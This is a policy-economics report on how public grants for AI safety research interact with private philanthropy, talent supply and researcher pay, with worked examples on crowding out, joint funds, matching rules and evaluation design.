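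The main argument for a low *r* is that AI safety competes with other causes for the same fortune. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient has tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, which means moving money until the last dollar does as much good in one place as in another. If a government paid for the best safety projects, the next safety dollar would do less good, and Coefficient would have a reason to spend it on other causes.

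In the donor model with a fixed overall budget, field-level crowding out equals the share of the budget that goes to other causes. Coefficient plans to spend more than $1 billion on AI in 2026. It has also promised $1 billion to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends, and it funds biosecurity and farm animal welfare. If roughly half its budget goes to other causes, then under this model a $100 million public programme would lead it to move about $50 million out of AI safety.

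That is a pessimistic estimate, because Coefficient's budget is growing and it doesn't always compare returns across causes. Berger writes of "some zero-sum budget decisions", but also says that nearly every fund has more to spend in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient responded to growth by halving the cost-effectiveness it requires of global health projects. If it did the same in AI safety, freed money would stay in the field but pay for somewhat weaker projects.

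Global health can absorb freed money with less work from a funder's staff than AI safety can. Coefficient raised its promise to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion within seven months, and says this takes little administrative work because GiveWell chooses the grants. GiveWell could probably place $50 million this year that Coefficient's AI staff could not.

The GiveWell decision also suggests that Coefficient may react to public grants before they arrive. Coefficient made the increase partly because it expects other donors to give more in future, so it wants to fund the best projects while they still need money and help grantees grow. If it expected a large public programme for AI safety in 2028, the same reasoning would favour spending more on safety in 2027. A researcher who compared the two years would then see private giving fall and overestimate crowding out.

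Over the next year or two, Coefficient seems more likely to delay spending freed money than to move it out of AI safety. A permanent programme would increase the risk that it moves freed money elsewhere, because Coefficient could account for the public funding each time it set its budgets.

### One family's fortune

In AI safety, *r* depends largely on whether Tuna and Moskovitz would keep funding the field, rather than on the average choice of hundreds of independent donors. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026, and by Manifund's figures Moskovitz also supplies 46 percent of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

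Good Ventures' wealth is unstable. Coefficient Giving (2025) said in December 2025 that the foundation's available assets had grown by roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. In July 2026, it warned that much of the future giving it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets". If those assets lost value just as governments started to spend more on safety, Good Ventures might cut its safety grants for reasons unrelated to the public money, but the cut would look like crowding out.

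Coefficient sees the concentration as a weakness. It says other donors can correct its blind spots, and admits it was slow to recognise how useful technical safety work had become. A public programme with its own reviewers could also correct those blind spots, even if it displaced some of Coefficient's money.

### The other philanthropies

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) to compare applications. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post who has done this work describes it as funding organisations that seem good and underfunded. A laboratory that had just won a public grant would seem less underfunded, so the money SFF would have given it would probably go to another applicant. Most of SFF's money goes to reducing risks from AI, which suggests a high *r*. But the size of a round is flexible. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million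 in its 2026 main round and recommended $63 million. Its donors could presumably also give less than planned if public money had covered the strongest applicants.

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, has also used a rule close to matching. He offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, another grantmaking platform, on the condition that other funders also gave $10 million.

If a laboratory that Longview Philanthropy had recommended to a donor won a public grant, the donor could ask for another safety project or choose a different cause, such as nuclear weapons policy, for which Longview also runs a fund. Money already in Longview's Frontier AI Fund is more likely to stay in AI safety.

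Schmidt Sciences overlaps most with public programmes because it concentrates on academic research. In 2026 it invited proposals on trustworthy AI, interpretability and safety among multiple AI agents. If a university team won public money for a project Schmidt would have funded, Schmidt could fund the next proposal on its list. But Manifund describes Schmidt's wider AI portfolio as more focused on useful applications and faster AI progress than on safety. If Schmidt left safety research to governments and moved its safety budget to those other areas, *r* would be 0. That shift would affect only a small part of the field's money.

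### Work that public money cannot easily reach

Foundations have a reason to keep their money in the field if governments leave important work unfunded. A government is unlikely to pay for a campaign against its own AI policy, or for an investigation into whether its testing institute is too close to AI companies. Even if it did, the public might not trust the result. Coefficient says money is less fungible in policy work, because a group's funders affect its influence. For example, a conservative group benefits from conservative donors, and a group working on European policy from European donors.

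Public grants also leave out some technical work. The second cycle of AI Forge is open to American universities, so an independent non-profit cannot apply on its own. Philanthropies can also act faster. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up a safety institute. Most public agencies would need far longer to run a competition.

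However, much of the work that only private donors will fund is not AI safety research. Suppose a foundation moves $1 million away from a university laboratory, giving $600,000 to a group that lobbies for AI regulation and $400,000 to a team that tests models. Then *r* is 0.4 if the field means only technical research and 1 if it also includes policy work. A government that wants more research should use the lower figure, although the lobbying might reduce the risks from AI more than the laboratory's research would have.

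### When a foundation moves from a university to an evaluator

Suppose a foundation gives $3 million a year to a university group that studies the inner workings of AI models, and $2 million to a non-profit that tests companies' models before release. A government then gives the university group $3 million. The foundation cuts its gift to the group by $2.4 million. It gives $1.8 million of this to the non-profit and $300,000 to biosecurity, and keeps $300,000 for later.

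| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government to the university group | 0 | $3.0m |
| Foundation to the university group | $3.0m | $0.6m |
| Foundation to the evaluator | $2.0m | $3.8m |
| Total for AI safety | $5.0m | $7.4m |

Here *d* is 0.8 (2.4 ÷ 3) and *r* is 0.75 (1.8 ÷ 2.4), so field-level crowding out is 0.2. If the foundation later spends the $300,000 it held on safety, *r* rises to 0.875 and field-level crowding out falls to 0.1.

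The university group has gained only $600,000, but the displacement may still be good for the field, because the government has in effect paid for independent testing that it could not easily have funded directly. The evaluator could not have applied to a programme for universities, and if it needed the money badly, it might have had to earn it from the companies whose models it tests.

The field could also lose from the switch. The foundation may have let the university group follow unexpected results, while the public grant pays for a fixed list of tasks. The group now depends on a government that could cut its funding, and the foundation might not return if that happened. The evaluator may also use the money less effectively than the university group did. If each extra dollar at the evaluator does as much good as 80 cents at the university, the field gains the equivalent of $2.04 million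 instead of $2.4 million.

The evaluator might even refuse the money. If it gets $2 million from other sources and wants no more than half its income from one funder, it can't accept the extra $1.8 million until others give as much. An organisation might want such a limit for the reasons given in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which says that having several funders protects the laboratory's independence and helps it survive changes in funding. A preference for several funders can therefore make freed money harder to place, even though it helps public grants attract private money at some organisations.

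### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation makes grants like a philanthropy, but its wealth is a large stake in a frontier AI company. Manifund cites an Inside Philanthropy report that the Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million.

Even without the stake, *r* would be hard to predict, because the Foundation's AI resilience programme covers much more than model safety. If a government took over a $10 million model-safety project, the Foundation could spend the freed money on detecting new viruses. Its AI resilience budget would stay the same, but *r* would be 0. Without a published list of grants, outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

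The stake also creates a conflict of interest. An independent test that found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models could reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to fund other recipients instead of a critical evaluator, though there is no evidence that it has acted on this reason. Coefficient has tried to avoid a similar conflict. When it invests in for-profit AI companies, by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

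If the Foundation delays a grant, it may keep more OpenAI shares instead. This gives OpenAI no new cash, but the amount the Foundation can later spend on safety will then depend on how well the company does.

To measure crowding out, it makes sense to count the Foundation's grants as philanthropy and OpenAI's own safety teams as company spending, and to track both. Suppose a $10 million public programme leads the Foundation to withdraw $4 million from one laboratory and give $3 million of it to another. OpenAI also drops a $2 million safety project and spends the savings on its next model. Philanthropic funding falls by $1 million, or 0.1 of the public money. With OpenAI's project included, *d* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, so field-level crowding out is 0.3.

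## When researchers are scarcer than money

A public grant can draw researchers away from other safety projects without reducing those projects' funding. Suppose a university wins a $1 million grant and hires two people from a laboratory that a foundation supports. The foundation keeps giving the same amount, so *d* is 0. But the laboratory now has two vacancies, and if nobody suitable is looking for work, it can fill them only by outbidding another laboratory for its staff. In that case, spending on AI safety rises by $1 million, but the same people do the research for higher pay.

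Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, notes that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. If the number cannot change, extra money can only raise pay. Romer stresses that this problem is separate from crowding out. Economists at the US Congressional Budget Office estimate that an extra federal dollar for non-defence research brings in 25 cents of other research spending (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*). With a fixed number of researchers and no other costs, the whole $1.25 would go into higher pay.

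Higher pay can even look like crowding in. If a company has to pay its researchers 5 percent more to keep them, it spends more on research without doing more of it. A study that measures only spending would record this as a rise in private research.

### Pay when American research budgets grew

Using survey data, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in work related to defence. Romer gives the example of the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to national income. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent.

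Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on Goolsbee's findings. A general boom in engineering is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the military was also ordering more weapons, which takes engineers too, so research money may not explain the whole increase.

Salaries make up most research spending, so Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. At that rate, a programme estimated to produce $100 million of extra research would actually produce about $67 million to $77 million. Companies that receive no federal money also have to pay their scientists more, so Goolsbee argues that government funding directly crowds out private invention.

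### Raises at companies that win grants

A company that wins a grant can also spend some of it on higher pay. Howell and Brown (2023), in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, studied the Department of Energy's small-business grants with the same cut-off method Howell had used to study venture capital. Winning a grant immediately raised employees' average earnings by 2.9 percent. Only people who already worked at the company benefited, and those who had been there longest gained the most.

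In an earlier draft, Howell and Brown (2019) report that a typical grant of $150,000 was worth about $22,000 per employee, and that nobody checked how the company spent it. They think employees of a start-up short of cash accept low pay at first and expect more once the company can afford it. In their survey of grant winners, 56 percent of 97 respondents said they had made such arrangements. Part of the grant therefore pays for work the staff have already done.

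The winners also hired more staff and earned more revenue, so the raises did not use up all the benefit. It is unclear how long the raises took to add up to the value of the grant. The 2019 draft gives two to three years for the average company, while NBER's *Wage Effects of R&D Grants to Small Private High-Tech Firms* (2020) gives four to nine.

These raises have a different cause from the ones Goolsbee found. If the companies had been bidding for scarce researchers, new employees should have gained too. A grant to a safety start-up could therefore lead to raises even if researchers were easy to find.

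### How much research the extra money buys

When researchers are scarce, the effect of extra money depends on how many more people take up the work as pay rises. Let *e* be the elasticity of supply, so that 1 percent higher pay brings in *e* percent more researchers. If *N* is the number of researchers, *w* their pay and *A* a constant, then

*N* = *A* × *w*^*e*

Total spending, *S*, is *N* × *w*. Solving the first equation for *w* and substituting it into the second shows that *N* grows in proportion to

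*S*^(*e*/(1 + *e*))

Suppose private funders spend $60 million a year on 300 safety researchers who cost $200,000 each, and a government adds $12 million, or 20 percent.

| | Cost per researcher | Paid with private money | Paid with public money | All researchers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public money | $200,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 | – |
| *e* = 0 | $240,000 | 250 | 50 | 300 | 0 |
| *e* = 1 | $219,000 | 274 | 55 | 329 | 9.5% |
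| *e* = 4 | $207,000 | 289 | 58 | 347 | 16% |

When *e* is 1, the government pays for 55 researchers, but the field gains only 29. Private projects have 26 fewer, although private funders spend as much as before.

A smaller programme would not avoid this, because it would still raise pay slightly for everyone in the field. However small the programme, roughly *e*/(1 + *e*) of each extra dollar buys additional research, which is 50 cents when *e* is 1 and 80 cents when *e* is 4.

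The table assumes that private budgets stay fixed. With field-level crowding out of 0.14, as in the worked example at the start of this report, the $12 million grant would add $10.3 million to total spending. When *e* is 1, the field would then gain 25 researchers instead of 29.

It also assumes that researchers' pay is the only cost. Campbell and colleagues estimate that labour accounts for 54 percent of federal spending on non-defence research. If labour's share were the same in AI safety, and each researcher needed a fixed amount of equipment at a constant price, 20 percent more spending would add 12.4 percent more researchers when *e* is 1 and still none when *e* is 0.

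Finally, new researchers in the table are assumed to be as productive as existing ones. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) found that the early patents of American inventors who first patented in the 2000s received about 30 percent fewer citations than those of inventors who started in the 1980s. This may be because a growing profession draws in less able people, but Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may instead have had less experience, or more to learn before they could invent anything. If new safety researchers were 30 percent less productive, the 29 in the table would do the work of about 20 existing ones.

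### How easily AI safety can find more people

If pay were the only cost, Goolsbee's 30 to 50 percent would correspond to an *e* of roughly 2 to 3.3. AI safety could have a higher *e*, because it is small compared with AI research as a whole. Training a physicist takes many years, but an engineer who already builds AI models may be able to switch to safety research within months.

Romer considers the argument that grants can move researchers to better projects even when the number of researchers is fixed. He notes that even strong supporters of research subsidies hesitate to claim that governments choose projects better than the market does. The argument is more convincing for AI safety, because moving people into the field is part of the purpose of the grants. If a grant attracts an engineer from a team that makes models more capable, one more person works on safety, even though the total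 number of AI researchers stays the same. The field gains nothing if the engineer comes from another safety team.

Safety projects compete with technology companies for these people. Manifund lists fellowships at Schmidt Sciences' AI institute that pay $160,000, with interpretability among the priorities. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds is advertising two software engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000. So even within philanthropy, an engineer can earn at least 50 percent more building software than on one of these fellowships. A few advertisements are weak evidence of average pay, and frontier companies may offer far more than either employer.

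Newcomers seem easier to find than experienced researchers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes its fellowship, which places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS reports that it has 527 alumni and that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Some of them would have entered the field without the fellowship, so this percentage does not show how many researchers MATS added. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety and biosecurity, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, nearly all in 2026, so it evidently doesn't take much money to get people to try this work.

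Even so, MATS calls reducing the risks of powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". The main shortage may be of people who can lead projects or supervise others. Nearly one mentor per fellow is a lot of supervision, and a ten-week fellowship can't produce new mentors. If each new project needs an experienced leader, *e* could be high for junior researchers while extra grants mostly raise senior researchers' pay.

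### What rejected applications show

Funders turn away many more applicants than they accept. The platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first round, which closed in July 2026, and gave $1 million to 33 of them. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

Judging by these numbers, hundreds of people might do safety research if someone paid them, but grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed only 91 applications and screened out 143. At least 58 of the endorsed projects got no money in that round. At the average award of about $30,000, funding 58 more would have cost roughly $1.8 million, a small sum compared with what philanthropies give to the field.

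Some of those 58 may have found money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and two other sources, so one project can appear in several funders' lists of rejected applications. Applying can also take little effort. BlueDot estimates that applying for its smallest grants takes 15 minutes, and Coefficient Giving filters out seemingly AI-generated submissions to one of its programmes. A rise in applications may therefore reflect better writing tools more than growth in the number of researchers.

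Funding a good project that would otherwise get no money may not add a researcher to AI safety. If the applicant already works at a safety laboratory and would leave to run the project, the grant would move a researcher within the field. The best evidence would be what the 58 applicants did next. If most went back to jobs outside AI safety, a lack of money was holding back the field's growth. If most joined other safety projects, a larger grant round would have changed what they worked on more than how many people worked on safety.

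### Paying for computing instead

A government can support research by giving researchers equipment, which avoids bidding up their pay. Romer argues that if this is the aim, subsidising equipment directly costs much less than subsidising whole research budgets. Equipment accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending in the 1990s, but computing can take a far larger share of spending on experiments with large AI models.

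AI safety uses a small share of the world's AI chips, so donations for computing are unlikely to raise its price much. Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing time to British researchers. Mercor, which runs a platform of paid experts, has promised $5 million for safety research. That money can cover fees for using AI models as well as researchers' time.

Extra computing power helps only researchers who are short of it. A team that waits weeks to run an experiment could get much more done, while a team that lacks someone to design experiments might leave its allocation unused. More computing also makes each researcher more productive, so laboratories that receive it may want to hire more people, which would again push up pay.

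### Hiring now and training for later

Higher pay should attract more students into research over time, but Romer doubted that American universities respond quickly. He had an assistant ask 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none supplied the distribution of salaries. Universities also awarded no more engineering bachelor's degrees in 1995 than in 1981.

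Foreign students responded more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to non-citizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number awarded to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. A country's *e* may therefore depend on its visa rules as much as on what it pays.

Campbell and colleagues use estimates by Fieldhouse and Mertens of what happens after American research budgets rise. The number of researchers peaks after about five years, and the effect disappears by about the tenth. New doctorates in science and engineering start to rise only after about six years and peak around the tenth. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the extra researchers stay only while the money lasts, which fits the departures from universities after the military cuts of the 1970s. They also assume that everyone who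 earns one of the extra doctorates would have been a researcher anyway, so the lasting gain in their model is better training rather than a larger number of researchers.

How much training a grant pays for depends on whom it employs. Most people employed on federal research projects are students or postdoctoral researchers, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. But in the data that Campbell and colleagues use, only about 20 percent of the people universities add when their grants grow are students and postgraduate researchers, while 41 percent are research staff and 28 percent are faculty. A government that wants to train safety researchers may need to fund studentships directly.

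A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until the early 2030s, which could be too late for the most urgent research. Short fellowships can add researchers sooner by recruiting people who already have technical skills. A three-year public programme that pays only for experienced staff would have to hire most of them from the existing pool, so it would push up pay and add less research than its budget suggests.

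Some of the people a government trains will also leave the country. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, found that 25 percent of research-active scientists and engineers with American doctorates move abroad within 15 years. This reduces the American government's return on funding a doctoral student, but the field of AI safety loses nothing if a researcher trained in California continues the same work in London.

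## Joint funds, matching conditions and grants aimed at neglected work

A government that wants to avoid displacing private money can put its money into a joint fund with companies and philanthropies, require grant recipients to raise private money as well, or pay only for work that private funders neglect. Public grants can still displace private money under any of these arrangements.

### The Alignment Project

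The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a joint fund that started with over £15 million in July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the British research agency ARIA as an original backer and Amazon as a contributor of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. In February 2026, new backers added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which brought the total to £27 million.

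Researchers wanted far more money than the fund had. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 of them.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for summer 2026. By mid-August the UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said the first round had awarded over £27 million. The £12 million added to the original £15 million therefore seems to have enlarged the first round instead of paying for a second. At the average award of about £450,000, £15 million would have paid for roughly 33 projects instead of 60.

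The government has not published how much of the £27 million is public money. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), describes the project as a funding consortium distributing up to £27 million but does not give the public share.

The partners may also manage part of the total themselves. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, pays for four of the projects through its own AI safety programme, at $165,000 each for the first year (presumably Canadian dollars). The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also separates projects that the institute funds directly from the rest, recommending four to six months for those projects and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. If CIFAR would have spent the same money on Canadian safety research anyway, bringing it under the Alignment Project's name made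 the fund larger without adding any research.

### What OpenAI's £5.6 million added

Private contributions to a public fund count as crowding in only if the money would otherwise have been spent outside AI safety. OpenAI's £5.6 million, for example, adds private money to the field if OpenAI would otherwise have spent it on something like training its next model, but not if it would have given it to other outside safety researchers or to its own safety team.

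OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the contribution "complements our internal alignment work", according to the UK government. That may well be true, but OpenAI doesn't publish its safety budget, so outsiders can't check whether the internal work shrank. Moving the money out of the company could be useful even if total spending stayed the same, because independent researchers can publish findings that a company might prefer to withhold.

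The fund may plausibly have attracted new money from companies that wanted to support outside research but had no staff to choose projects. Good grantmakers are scarce, and the institute had already recruited expert reviewers and sorted through 800 applications. The chance to rely on that work would explain why OpenAI joined seven months after the launch, but so would a wish for good relations with a government that tests its models.

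Officials often report such contributions as leverage, meaning private money per unit of public money. If governments supplied £10 million of the £27 million, the fund could claim that each public pound had attracted £1.70 of private money. If three-quarters of that private money would have gone to safety research anyway, each public pound would have added only about 43 pence of private funding for safety research, but the fund's accounts would be the same.

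### Two other joint programmes

Joint funds can also draw private money towards a government's priorities. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced $20 million over two years for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn from data. The NSF's partners were Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. That would be a quarter of the $20 million if the total includes it.

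The NSF alone chose the winners. The philanthropies could read the proposals and the reviewers' summaries and observe the selection, but their staff could not take part in any proposal. The NSF later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million. At least five were about self-driving cars, robots, power grids or other autonomous systems, and only two were clearly about generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

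If the 11 projects were equal in size, the two on generative AI received about $2 million. Open Philanthropy's share for one of the two years would have been half its grant, or $2.5 million. A donor interested only in generative AI would therefore have bought more of that research by funding it directly, even though the programme's public money was probably three times the donor's own. Open Philanthropy may have had broader aims, since the programme could bring established engineering professors into AI safety, and some methods for making a robot safe may carry over to other AI systems.

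A newer programme leaves each funder more control. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on the risks of interactions between many AI agents working for different people or companies. The other funders are ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders consider applications together, but one or more of them pay for each chosen project and may add their own conditions. Grants run up to $1 million over one or two years, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in autumn 2026.

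Each funder could have spent its share alone, so the $10 million total is weak evidence of crowding in. But the arrangement makes it harder for funders to hide their plans from one another, which GiveWell identified as a problem when each hopes another will pay. If ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both like a proposal, they can agree which of them will fund it, and the other can fund the next one on the list.

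### Requiring recipients to raise private money

Under a matching rule, an agency pays a grant only if the recipient also raises private money, often a dollar for each public dollar. Andreoni and Payne suggested requiring this of charities because, based on their estimates, they attributed crowding out to charities that stopped asking for gifts. By those estimates, a charity could recover the 76 cents in gifts it lost per grant dollar by spending about 13 cents on fundraising, and a matching rule would give it a reason to do so.

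The amount of private money a matching requirement adds to AI safety depends on where recipients get it. Suppose an agency offers a laboratory $1 million if it raises another $1 million from foundations.

| Source of the private $1 million | Laboratory's private income | Private money for other safety projects | Total for AI safety, including the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts the laboratory would have received anyway | No change | No change | +$1m |
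| A foundation's grant to another safety laboratory | +$1m | −$1m | +$1m |
| Money that would have gone to malaria nets | +$1m | No change | +$2m |
| None found, so the agency keeps the grant | No change | No change | 0 |

The agency could report a full one-to-one match in each of the first three rows. To rule out the case in the first row, it could count only increases over the previous year's private income. But Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so many laboratories would probably have met that condition without trying to raise more.

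A matching grant can raise a company's own research spending by much less than the amount it matches. Companies matched most of Israel's research subsidies shekel for shekel, but by Lach's published estimate, each shekel of subsidy raised their own research spending by only 0.23 shekels on average.

A match might also attract donors because their money seems to go twice as far. This works less well if the agency has a fixed budget and more matched applicants than it can fund. If a foundation then gives $1 million to one laboratory, the $1 million of public money that matches it would otherwise have gone to another. The foundation has redirected public money, but the field has gained only the foundation's own $1 million. A funder that cares about the whole field therefore has no extra reason to give. Andreoni and Bergstrom found much the same for subsidies that a government pays for by cutting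 its own spending on the cause.

The matching rule favours laboratories with good connections. A group that Coefficient has funded for years may find a match easily, while a new group at a university that no safety funder has visited may not find one at all. The agency would then give the most to laboratories that foundations already like. This would waste one of the main advantages of a public programme, that its reviewers might notice good work the few large philanthropies have missed.

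NSF's programme did the opposite and barred applicants from volunteering to share costs. Without that rule, a rich university could try to improve its chances by promising its own money.

An agency could reduce the disadvantage for newcomers by choosing winners on merit first and then giving them, say, six months to find a match. Heutel's finding that grants attracted more gifts to younger charities suggests that a public award might help newcomers find one. However, the European Union's Seal of Excellence, a certificate without money, brought companies no measurable benefit. A conditional award might work better because it comes with money once the match is found. Still, an agency should probably exempt new laboratories from the matching requirement or ask them for a much smaller match.

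### AI Forge and the problems that companies neglect

A public grant displaces no other funding if nobody else would pay for the project. Several safety programmes try to select such projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The multi-agent call asks whether a market failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Applicants have a strong incentive to claim that their projects qualify, which weakens both tests.

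AI Forge chose its neglected problems before asking for proposals. Its research agenda, published by NSF and DARPA, argues that military and intelligence agencies need AI systems that can meet strict certification rules and operate where mistakes can kill people. According to the agenda, this research is underfunded because companies see no quick profit in it.

Eight frontier companies and AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. The companies know what their own teams are working on, so they can warn an agency against paying for the same work. But they also have a reason to suggest problems that they would otherwise have to pay to solve themselves. Universities are supposed to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so the companies could use them for free.

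DARPA presents this as a benefit, telling companies that the programme lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". The agenda also says that AI Forge should reduce the risk of these research directions until frontier companies want to invest in them. That investment would be crowding in, but a company might instead take the results and spend nothing further.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes plans for several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The program capped first-cycle budgets at $1.5 million, excluding computing. Five awards of that size would cost $7.5 million, about 2 percent of what Coefficient committed to technical safety and fieldbuilding in 2025.

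The programme has no results to judge it by yet. In late August 2026, its website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA's page still listed no awards in late October.

### Whether companies really neglect these problems

Frontier companies don't publish their safety spending by topic, so nobody can test AI Forge's premise directly. The table below instead compares six of the 15 challenges with a company's likely reasons to work on each. The ratings are judgements. The challenge on secure sandboxes has two rows because it includes stopping data leaks.

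| AI Forge problem | A company's own reason to pay for it | Risk of displacing company research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why an agent failed without seeing inside the model | Weak, because a company can look inside its own models | Low |
| Stopping an agent from leaking data between classification levels | Mainly government contracts | Low |
| Shared benchmarks for resistance to attack | Weak, because rivals benefit equally | Low |
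| Defending groups of agents when an attacker controls some of them | Growing; Google DeepMind helps fund related research | Moderate |
| Secure sandboxes, which limit what an agent can do | Strong, because an agent that escapes can harm customers and outsiders | High |
| Correcting an agent while it is working | Strong, because customers want reliable agents | High |
| Resisting harmful material hidden in training data | Strong, because companies train on data from the open internet | High |

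The premise seems right for problems that matter mainly to outsiders or to the military. It looks doubtful for sandboxes, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both had security incidents with their models, which gives them reason to contain the models better. Google DeepMind's part in the multi-agent call also shows that a frontier company will pay outsiders to study problems close to those on the list.

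A company may still do too little when it has a strong reason to act. For example, it might build a sandbox that is only good enough for office work, while an intelligence agency needs one that a hostile government cannot break. A grant for the extra security would displace little private funding, but a grant for sandboxes in general could pay for work that several companies are already doing.

AI Forge's premise also concerns only industry. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on interpretability in 2026, and other philanthropies fund work on controlling AI systems. Public funding for a university interpretability project could therefore displace foundation money even if no company worked on the subject.

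Neglect alone does not make a project worth funding. Suppose project A does 10 units of good for $1 million, but a foundation would have paid for it with 60 percent probability. Project B does 5 units for the same price, and nobody else would fund it. If the foundation would spend any freed money on another safety project that does 8 units of good, a public grant to A adds 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 units, more than the 5 from B. If the foundation would take the money out of the field, the grant to A adds only 4. An agency that funded only neglected work would choose B in both cases, which would be the wrong choice whenever foundations keep most of their freed money in AI safety.

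An agency could ask foundations which applicants they plan to support. Foundation staff would often know, but a foundation that expects the government to fill any gap has a reason to say it has no plans. Its answers would be more reliable if it gave them before learning which applicants the agency favoured.

### Records that would show what a programme added

To estimate *d*, evaluators need to compare winners with similar applicants who lost, because a programme's spending and paper counts don't show what would have happened without the grants. The agency would have to keep every reviewer's score, the final ranking, the cut-off and the reason for any exception. It would also need the income by funder of every applicant, winner or loser, for a few years before and after the decision.

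Agencies rarely have leverage over applicants they have rejected, so they should ask all applicants to agree to follow-up surveys when they apply. Public grant lists such as Manifund's Trace database could fill some gaps. AI Forge handles submissions, evaluation and project records on one platform, which should make the scores easy to keep.

The 41 shortlisted applicants that the Alignment Project did not fund are a natural comparison group for those it did. But the institute's researchers helped everyone on the shortlist improve their proposals, so some unfunded applicants may have won foundation money that they would not have won without this help. That would make the funded applicants' private income look low in comparison and exaggerate *d*.

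The samples are also small. Suppose that changes in private income vary between applicants by about £500,000 (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the programme, and that the average grant is £450,000. The table shows how large *d* would then have to be for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

| Comparison | Winners | Losers | Smallest *d* the study would probably detect |
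|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants close to the cut-off | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| The whole shortlist | 60 | 41 | 0.63 |
| A draw among 40 similar proposals | 20 | 20 | 0.98 |
| The same draw in four rounds | 80 | 80 | 0.49 |

Comparing winners and losers across the whole shortlist can detect a smaller effect than comparing those near the cut-off, but it brings back the selection problem, since the winners had better proposals. Reviewers could avoid this by funding the proposals they were sure about, rejecting the weak ones, and choosing at random among those they could not confidently rank. Even then, one round could detect only crowding out that was close to full. Four rounds could detect a *d* of about 0.5, which is above most estimates for universities but below Andreoni and Payne's figure for charities.

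Even with a draw, evaluators would need to know whether a foundation had moved money from a winner to a loser, since such a switch makes *d* look too large. To estimate *r*, they would also need to know the foundations' plans. Before each round, the main philanthropies could give an independent evaluator their planned safety budgets and a sealed list of the applicants they expect to fund, with amounts. The evaluator could then compare these plans with the grants the philanthropies later made.

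Researchers may be scarcer than money, so the agency should also record the previous employer of each person it pays. If 30 people join funded projects and 25 of them come from other safety laboratories, the field has gained at most five researchers, unless those laboratories replaced them with people new to AI safety.
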